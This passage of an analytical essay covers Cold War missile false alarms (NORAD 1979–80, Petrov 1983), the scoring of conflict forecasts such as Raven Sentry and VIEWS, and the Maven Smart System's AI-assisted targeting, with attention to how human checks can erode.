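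Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the story. The National Security Archive disputes it. NORAD was testing software on its main computers, and the simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The staff had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds.

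### The faulty chip of 1980

On 28 May 1980 SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. Nobody took alert action, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The same fault returned on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. and lasted much longer. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), is the main source for the timings below, and some steps come from Hart and Goldwater.

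| Minutes from first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 missiles from submarines, quickly rising to 200 | SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no launches |
| Under 2 | | SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2 to 6 | SAC: display cleared | Crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
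| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed | The duty officer called a missile display conference, raised it to a threat assessment conference and asked for NORAD's judgement |
| 12 to 32 | | NORAD declared that there was no attack; Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

Hart and Goldwater report that the officers disbelieved the warning for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off the Pacific Command's launch procedure, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had given its assessment.

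A faulty 46-cent chip in a small communications computer at NORAD caused the 1980 false warnings. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its staff didn't see the false numbers.

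The false warning recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. A software change meant to catch the fault had not worked. SAC's crews started their engines again. Within two minutes the posts were in a missile display conference, where NORAD immediately declared "no confidence" in the displays. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that officers kept the response below that level, which agrees with Brown.

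In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. He called a third time to say the alarm was false, a minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, given the hour and the 2s in the missile counts, and a later National Security Archive headline quotes Odom saying that he had monitored that night's conference call. Neither Brown nor the senators mention any call to Brzezinski, so the detail about the last minute rests on Brzezinski's memory as Gates retold it.

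### What NORAD changed

After the false warning of November 1979, NORAD got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million. After the false warnings of June 1980, its engineers added software to compare each outgoing message with the data used to produce it. They also replaced the imitation attack warning with an ordinary test message and installed a display that showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving. NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, and the command posts kept a voice line open to identify false displays quickly.

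SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. Both independent sources had been available to him before the change, but his orders had not required him to check both.

Odom wanted an outside commission to check the warning system, arguing in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who decide whether an attack is happening should stay separate from those who manage the response, because the two jobs call for different judgements and both would have to be done under extreme pressure. They admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

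The repairs dealt with the known faults, but Brown warned Carter in July 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. He also told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring and that the computers at NORAD and other commands still processed data differently.

### Petrov in September 1983

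Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The error was later attributed to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which a satellite had detected as rocket flames.

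Most of what is publicly known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave long afterwards. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* that he had relied partly on a gut feeling. He also said that five missiles made little sense because he had learned to expect a massive American attack, and that Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack.

The radars could not see beyond the horizon, so in the first minutes they would have shown nothing even if the missiles were real. Waiting for them would have used up time that the leadership needed. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that another group of operators had registered no missiles either, but that his instructions were to rely on the computer. The argument that a real attack would have involved more than five missiles depended on an assumption about American strategy. Soviet leaders also feared a strike designed to kill them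 before they could respond, which might have begun with only a few missiles.

Petrov's technical knowledge gave him a better reason for doubt. He was an engineer who had worked on the system and its operating instructions, and he only occasionally served as duty officer. He knew that the satellites were new and, by his account, that the authorities had put the system into service before it was ready. An officer who knew only the manual would have had less reason to question a rating of high reliability. Even so, Petrov could not have known that night that sunlight had caused the warning, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50.

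Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch, and there is no good evidence that anyone above him had ordered a launch. Popular accounts overstate his role. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) says that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. If he had reported an attack, senior commanders could still have waited for the radars, though nobody knows whether they would have. His report mattered because it spared frightened leaders a decision they would have had to make in minutes.

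### How much a second alarm adds

One alarm should not convince anyone that an attack is under way, even if the sensor is very good, because real attacks can be much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is none. Only about 1% of alarms would then signal a real attack.

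In 100 million such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so a single alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack.

A second sensor that is just as good, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors give an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91%. If the second sensor is working, has had time to detect any missiles and shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

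A second display fed by the same faulty data adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 1%. On 3 June the displays at SAC and the Pentagon both depended on one small computer at NORAD. They differed only because the chip inserted 2s at random. If it had sent every post the same plausible number, the officers would have had only one of their three reasons to doubt the warning. The simulation of the previous November was more dangerous in this respect because its designers had made it look like an attack.

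The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If a crisis has raised the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same sensor raises it to about 91%. If the second sensor then shows nothing, the chance is still 9%. An escalation estimate supplies this starting figure, so an error in it affects how commanders interpret every later alarm. A Soviet commander who believed the KGB's warnings in 1983 would have had reason to take the five missiles reported to Petrov far more seriously than Petrov did.

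### How much credit human judgement deserves

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that people had corrected the electronic failures in June 1980. GAO was less comfortable and wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

The American officers judged correctly with a great deal of help. Brown explained that sensor readings would appear on the same boards as the false numbers, and that the absence of those readings made the duty officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning. The officers also knew how the equipment worked and could speak to NORAD at once. Their success is good evidence for giving people independent data, but much weaker evidence of how well they would have judged with only a computer's conclusion.

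Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have been far more dangerous at another time, such as during a Soviet missile test. In March 1980, less than three months before the June failures, a Soviet submarine exercise caused an alarm when it launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands. The possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). If the chip had failed that night, the displays would have filled with false launches while the satellites were detecting real ones.

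The precautions were also risky, because Soviet officers might have seen the American bombers preparing and raised their own alert level, which the Americans would then have seen. When journalists asked the Pentagon about this, an unnamed defense official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The historical record is also a poor test of how reliably people handled false warnings. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data caused by equipment faults, though its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. Historians can study only the alarms that someone noticed, and all of those ended without a war. If one had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. Even without that bias, there are few cases to judge from. A process that failed half the time would still handle four threat assessment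 conferences safely about one time in sixteen.

No officer has had to recognise a real attack. Someone who dismissed every warning without looking at the sensors would have been right every time, as the officers who checked were. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the officers recognised the error on 3 June, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the fault.

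## Raven Sentry and the scoring of conflict forecasts

Unlike missile-warning crews, American intelligence officers in Afghanistan could test their warnings against a steady supply of real attacks. In 2019 and 2020 they developed Raven Sentry, an AI tool that estimated where insurgents were likely to attack next. Colonel Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College described the project in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the college's journal *Parameters*.

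### How Raven Sentry worked

As the United States withdrew troops and closed bases, its intelligence staff were losing people and sensors. A small group of officers with ties to special operations forces, nicknamed the "nerd locker", worked with private-sector engineers on a tool to fill part of the gap. They trained it on unclassified databases of past attacks, and some patterns went back to the Soviet war of the 1980s. Its other inputs included weather, calendar events, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely, for instance, when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30% illuminated and it was not raining.

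A Raven Sentry warning gave a place and the likelihood of an attack there. Analysts used it as a reason to look harder, and they could check the area with classified sources, such as spy satellites and communications intercepts, before anyone warned a commander. The tool ran on open sources, so an intercepted order to attack would be independent confirmation of its warning. Satellite images were a less independent check, because a decoy convoy could fool both commercial and spy satellites.

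By October 2020 Raven Sentry had reached 70% accuracy, and Spahr considered it about as accurate as human analysts but much faster. *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* (*The Economist*, 2024) explained that the figure meant an attack followed about 70% of the time when Raven Sentry gave its highest probabilities, 80% to 90%.

So the tool's highest probability estimates were somewhat too high. The accuracy figure also leaves out attacks that came without a warning. If insurgents carried out 100 attacks and the tool issued 20 top-level warnings, 14 of them correct, it would be 70% accurate but would have missed 86 attacks. Accuracy also depends on how specific the warnings are, since a warning of an attack somewhere in a violent province within a month would nearly always come true.

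Raven Sentry went out of use in August 2021, when the last American forces left Afghanistan. It had not run long enough to show whether the Taliban could have learned to fool it.

### The Brier score

A checker who wants to know whether an 85% warning deserved to be 85% needs a measure that takes the stated probability into account. The most common one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

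B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). The example below uses five invented forecasts of attack.

| Forecast | Attack? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 |
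| 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.64, so the score is 0.64 / 5 = 0.128. More than three-quarters of it comes from the 70% forecast of an attack that didn't happen. Two of the five cases ended in an attack, so someone who had said 40% every time would have scored 0.24.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest (best) when p equals q. If Raven Sentry's top warnings are treated as 85% forecasts of something that happened 70% of the time, their expected score is 0.0225 + 0.21, or about 0.23. The 0.0225 is the penalty for overconfidence, and the 0.21 would remain even if the forecast had been 70%.

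Forecast scores need to be compared with those of simple forecasts. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests forecasts of escalation in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, defining escalation as deaths over the next 14 days exceeding 130% of the two-week baseline. That happened in 21.0% of its 310 test cases, so a forecaster who always predicted no escalation would have been right 79% of the time, which sounds better than Raven Sentry. A forecaster who always gave a 21% chance of escalation would have had a Brier score of 0.166 and been perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but could not have told a commander which of the five countries to worry about. A system has to score below 0.166 on these cases for its forecasts to be useful.

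Some language models have done no better than such fixed answers. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) covers two older models, with 30 test cases per country. Answering from memory alone, Llama-3.3-70B caught all 53 escalations in seven countries that the paper classes as under-covered, but only by predicting escalation in all 210 cases. GPT-4o caught none of the 11 escalations in Ethiopia. A headquarters that saw only Llama's perfect detection rate would have badly misjudged the model. Newer models may do better.

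### What public forecasts get right

Outsiders can score the forecasts of the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) because the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University publish them, along with the code. Each month, the two institutions use VIEWS to forecast, up to three years ahead, how many people will die in armed conflicts involving a state. The forecasts cover countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, grid cells about 55 km across.

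VIEWS is good at identifying where large wars will continue. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These forecasts are useful to an aid agency, but most of the deadliest wars in any year were already under way the year before, and PRIO does not say how many of the ten someone would have got right by reusing the previous year's list.

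The number of deaths is harder to predict. For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half the 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time PRIO published the forecast. PRIO says the forecasts tend to err on the conservative side. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in one month, which shows how quickly new data can change a full-year estimate.

Simple methods are hard to beat. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models in an earlier VIEWS competition did worse than a forecast of no change. For the next competition, 13 teams predicted deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, its own benchmark, Conflictology, was leading for both countries and grid cells. Conflictology contains no theory of war; at country level, it treats the death toll from each of the past 12 months as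 equally likely to recur.

The competition asked for probabilities across a range of possible death tolls. Hegre and colleagues explain why with a forecast that gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The average is only 1.2 deaths, so a commander who saw only that figure would miss the risk of 120 deaths. The organisers scored these forecasts with a measure related to the Brier score, which applies the squared gap to every possible death toll.

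### Where they fail

VIEWS and competing models fail mainly at predicting new wars. Hegre and colleagues write that even sophisticated models tend to miss conflicts that break out in previously peaceful places. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) explains that models built on past violence cannot detect an escalation until it begins to show in the data, and cannot predict when a new conflict will start or an old one will end. The models also have few outbreaks to train on. About 87% of all country-months in the VIEWS data have no conflict deaths, and neither do 99% of the monthly records for grid cells.

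Forecasts for small areas are weaker still. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, compared VIEWS forecasts with actual deaths from August 2024 to July 2025. At grid level, VIEWS had an average R² (the share of the variation in deaths that a forecast accounts for) of 0.169, compared with 0.576 for their own model. However, their model competes with VIEWS, and they counted deaths from all organised violence, including massacres of civilians and fighting between militias. VIEWS forecasts only deaths in conflicts involving a state, and that difference alone would lower its score.

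*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example of a weak local forecast. In its map of the Kenya–Somalia border for the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but that many occurred in only 7. The forecast resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. This is a single example, and Schincariol is promoting a rival model, but *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports something similar about its own models. They assigned raised risk to whole clusters of cells near active fighting and were better at predicting where people would die than when.

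Warnings of new or continuing conflict can therefore often be wrong. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), a public map of the risk of at least ten deaths over 12 months, carries a notice that half of its conflict predictions are false positives. This unusually candid notice could be useful to a commander, because an analyst who has read it knows to look for other evidence before passing a warning on.

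### Why nuclear crises cannot be scored this way

Researchers know of these weaknesses because they can compare the forecasts with so many outcomes. A year of monthly forecasts for 191 countries produces 2,292 results. Hegre and colleagues still consider one year limited data, with scores that vary considerably over time. Nuclear crises are far rarer, and none has ended in a nuclear exchange.

If twenty crises are independent and each carries the same risk r of escalating to nuclear use, the chance that none escalates that far is (1 − r)²⁰.

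| True risk per crisis | Chance of twenty quiet crises | Brier score for stating this risk every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.0100 |

The record favours the lowest figure, but only weakly. If risks of 1%, 5% and 10% seemed equally likely beforehand, the twenty quiet crises would raise the probability that the risk is 1% to about 63%, leaving a 28% chance that it is 5% and a 9% chance that it is 10%. Even a 10% risk would produce twenty quiet crises in a row about one time in eight. The difference between 1% and 10% matters greatly to a government deciding how far to push an adversary.

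Waiting for more data does not help much. If each crisis had a 5% risk of escalating, 58 in a row would still pass without escalation about one time in twenty. At a 1% risk, the same would be true of 298 in a row. Real crises also differ, so twenty standoffs between careful leaders are weak evidence about the next one if it involves a reckless leader or a new weapon.

The Brier scores in the table are even less helpful. Because none of the twenty crises ended in nuclear war, the scores rank the forecasters by how little risk they stated, and someone who said 0% every time would have a perfect score. If the twenty-first crisis then ended in nuclear war, the forecaster who had always said 5% would move into first place, but the corrected ranking would come too late to help anyone.

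A staff could instead score forecasts of more frequent events, such as border clashes or troop mobilisations. This would be worth doing, because the chance of nuclear use in a crisis can be broken into steps:

P(nuclear use) = P(war) × P(nuclear use | war)

This assumes that nuclear use would come only after a war had begun. Records of past conflicts can help with the first term but are little help with the second, because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, against an enemy that had none. A system with an excellent record on border clashes could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about nuclear use without any of its scores showing the error.

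Another flaw in testing a language model on old crises is that its training data probably includes how they ended, a problem researchers call temporal leakage. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably make it reason as if it didn't. If a model gives a low risk of nuclear war for October 1962, its estimate may just reflect training data showing that the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully.

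### When a warning prevents the attack

Even where attacks are common, a good warning can worsen a system's score when commanders act on it. Suppose a system gives 100 warnings of attack at 70% and is perfectly calibrated, so that 70 attacks would follow if nobody responded. Commanders reinforce every threatened post, and half of the 70 attackers give up. The warnings have prevented 35 attacks, but the system's accuracy appears to have dropped from 70% to 35%, and its Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.35. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

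Raven Sentry's 70% accuracy may be too low if commanders responded to its warnings with reinforcements that prevented attacks. If engineers retrained a model on such a record without including the reinforcements in the data, they could teach it to ignore the usual signs of an attack, because the data would show those signs followed by no attack.

To correct for this, a checker needs to know who acted on each warning and how, but that information is often missing. According to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning but rarely tell its makers how, because of political sensitivities. One exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into rules for releasing money before a food crisis. Such rules would at least leave a record of what each forecast triggered,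 although they also give people less opportunity to question it.

Analysts can also score a warning by looking for preparations for an attack. If a warning says insurgents are about to strike a district centre and a drone finds armed men gathering nearby, the warning was sound even if the men go home when reinforcements arrive. Comparing the warnings commanders acted on with similar ones they ignored would also help, but commanders tend to act on the most serious warnings, so the two groups would differ from the start.

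The same reasoning can protect a bad system, because after any false alarm its defenders can claim that the response deterred the enemy. A KGB officer could have made that claim after the Soviet air alert during Able Archer, and only evidence of what NATO had planned could have refuted him.

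## AI-generated options in theatre command: the Maven Smart System

Raven Sentry gave analysts a place and a probability, and they decided how to respond. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, also proposes what to do. Staff can use it to find a target, compare the aircraft that could hit it and order the strike from one screen. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, by early 2026 it was licensed to every American combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs operations across a region such as the Middle East.

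### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the resulting system. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target for an analyst to confirm. The user can pick a target and compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can rank them. After the user orders the strike, the same screen shows its effects.

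Palantir later added language models. In November 2024 it announced plans to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Maven's users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, or work with assistants that use their organisation's information. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the author Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. The Pentagon bought Maven mainly for targeting, but an analyst who asks Claude what the enemy intends to do next is asking for an escalation estimate.

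Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) plays down Claude's part. It describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other components and does not recommend targets. Most of those components are older than any language model. But an interface that summarises can still mislead, and the false report about the Chinese ship began with a chatbot's summary of intelligence rather than with a targeting algorithm.

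### What is known of its use against Iran

American officials have confirmed in general terms that AI helped in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Central Command's spokesman told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", as quoted in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Another official said the number of users had doubled since January to more than 100,000. Stanley and the second official were promoting the programme, and "helped" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

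According to a summary by The Decoder, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

Accounts of how well Maven performed are mostly inference. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance to Al-Monitor (2026), which wrote that one could assume from the speed of the strikes that Maven had played a central role. None of these accounts gives the number of suggestions officers rejected, the time they spent on each, or the number that were wrong. Without those figures, a checker could not judge the system from the count of 13,000 strikes.

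The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the building ended up on the target list.

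Defense One concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. This is plausible but unproven, because a slower staff might have trusted the same outdated entry, and the published findings don't show that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Evidence that could have corrected the entry had existed for about a decade, but somebody needed to compare the entry with a recent image before the strike.

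### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Supporters of Maven often say that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

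The comparison covers only staff numbers, so any account of what happened to the checks the larger staff performed is an inference. Much of the old work was probably clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that were true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working at it full time, which is still three times as many people as in a cell of 20.

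Clerical work can also catch mistakes. An officer copying coordinates from one system to another sometimes notices that they fall on a school, though he may also copy them wrongly. Maven removes both possibilities. Some of the old checks may have moved into the software or to analysts outside the cell, and others may have stopped. The exercises could not fully settle this because the troops were firing at practice targets, which made the exercises a better test of speed than of whether the staff would recognise a school on the list.

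The time available to check each decision depends on the pace. Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In March 2026 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that it could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, including reading the evidence. A staff of 2,000 would have two hours. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, however, a cell with 20 people on duty around the clock would have had about 84 minutes for each target struck, though some of that time would have gone to targets that were not struck.

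The exercises did give the checkers close technical support. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The corps and the companies revised the software together every 90 days. Most of the 100,000 people who now use Maven are unlikely to have a developer to ask when an output looks odd.

### An option set's route through a headquarters

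Suppose a commander wants ways to stop an expected missile attack on an air base. Defense One, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes the staff sections that would handle such a request. The table's first column is based on that account, and the other two are inferences from each section's job.

| Section and task | What it can verify | What it will struggle to see |
|---|---|---|
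| Intelligence: lists possible targets and places not to strike | Whether images and intercepts support an entry | Objects that the software never flagged |
| Weaponeer: matches weapons to targets | Whether a weapon would do the intended damage | Whether the target is what the list says |
| Lawyer: advises on the consequences | Whether the expected harm is lawful on the stated facts | Whether those facts are still true |
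| Strategy and plans: turns the list into a war plan | Whether the strikes serve the commander's aim | Which options had already dropped out |
| Operations: writes the orders for units | Whether aircraft, crews and fuel are available | Why anyone chose the target |

A planned air strike normally takes 72 hours to go through this process, and the target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Staffs have recently kept much of this work in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that if new information moves a site to the no-strike list, a section working from an old copy may still bomb it. They want one shared database for air planning, which would remove that danger.

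An error in a shared database also reaches every section at once. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's claim that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. In June 1980, American officers distrusted a missile warning partly because their command posts were displaying different attacks. Staff sections that all read the same Maven entry have no such disagreement to alert them. However, the older systems may have offered less protection than one would expect from their number, because several of them could have copied the same bad record.

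The intelligence section may not see every product either. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to commands. He said "no human hands" would be involved in preparing or distributing it. An analyst at the receiving command could still check such a report, but nobody would have to read it before it was sent.

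### How escalation drops out of the score

No task in the table involves estimating how the other government will respond. The strategy section may consider that response, but the software's ranking does not have to. Palantir's 2023 demonstration of a battlefield planner shows how the options would be generated, though CSIS describes it as an illustration of planned features. An analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed courses of action, and uses the same screen to carry parts of one forward. In the Pentagon's later demonstrations of Maven, users compare strike options by time, distance and fuel.

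CSIS names those factors but gives no weights. In an invented scoring system, a planner might add one point for each minute, each 10 km and each tonne of fuel, and prefer the option with the lowest total. Here are two ways to strike the same missile launcher.

| Option | Minutes | Distance | Fuel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets on patrol, crossing a neutral country | 15 | 200 km | 3 tonnes | 38 |
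| Jets from a carrier, over open sea | 35 | 450 km | 7 tonnes | 87 |

The patrol ranks first by a wide margin. Now suppose that crossing the neutral country adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a wider war, and the sea route adds 1. If each percentage point adds w to an option's score, the scores become 38 + 4w and 87 + w. The sea route is better if w is more than about 16, meaning that the commander would accept about 16 minutes' delay to avoid one percentage point of added risk, as most commanders surely would. Leaving escalation out of the formula has the same effect as setting w to zero, even though nobody decided that the risk of a wider war should carry no weight.

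Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of this kind of failure, in which a system optimises for tactics and neglects the political consequences. Adding an escalation term to the score would only partly fix this. The 4% and 1% are themselves escalation estimates, and forecasts of rare events are hard to score. A doubtful estimate is also harder to question when it is folded into a total than when it is shown separately. A staff could show the military score and the political risk side by side and let the commander weigh them.

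A private warning to the other government is at an even greater disadvantage. A tool that compares strikes by flight time, distance and fuel load would leave it out entirely, rather than rank it low, because a warning has none of these.

### Options the commander never sees

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that this kind of omission is different from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the alternatives, and the commander can only approve or reject the one target left on the screen.

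In 2003, American Patriot air defence crews trusted their system's automatic classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. Talbert does not count this case as a triage trap, because the crews had the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight.

The two faults need different remedies. Let c be the chance that the best option reaches the screen, and j the chance that the commander chooses it if it does. The chance of choosing the best option is c × j. If c is 70% and j is 80%, that chance is 56%. Training that made the commander's judgement perfect would raise it only to 70%. Showing more options, so that the best one appeared 95% of the time, would raise it to 76% without extra training. A longer list might make choosing harder, but the commander would do worse than at the start only if j fell below 59%.

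Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in its output, even if that takes longer. He thinks the delay is worthwhile for some decisions, including strikes that might cause escalation. For missile defence, where seconds matter, he would accept less of this information.

Human staffs also remove options. The commander in 2003 did not see everything that 2,000 people had considered, and officers have long left out proposals they expected the general to dislike. But a commander can ask an officer what the staff rejected and why. Software could make this easier by keeping a complete record of what it left out, if someone has designed it to do so and staff have time to read it.

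A single anecdote from Talbert, about a training exercise, suggests how useful such a record can be. His team's AI was watching hotel cameras for a particular person. When he lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side door, the software gave that camera a low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the software only because the team had kept the video and had a reason, from the other sensor, to look at it.

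### What the tools could add

One argument for Maven is that older methods missed a lot. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. An analyst who can't look at most of the evidence is also filtering it, perhaps more or less at random. Software that finds the few relevant images could bring a commander options that no human staff would have noticed.

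Faster planning could also let a commander change a plan at short notice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to strike targets that had suddenly become important. One late change can affect aircraft, refuelling and crews throughout the plan, and people can rarely work through the effects in time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could produce a new schedule in minutes and leave the staff to review it. This would also help a commander who wanted to call off a strike for political reasons and needed to know what else would change.

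They point out that staff could use the time saved either to respond faster or to study the plan and explore alternatives. The second use is more valuable for verification, but it is still mostly hypothetical. Their air-planning system does not exist yet, and the army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, which would use the saved time on more targets. The risks they list include pressure to cut people and time, and the belief that the system "already cross-checks everything". A headquarters could guard against both by setting a minimum review time before it installs the software and staff get used to the faster pace.

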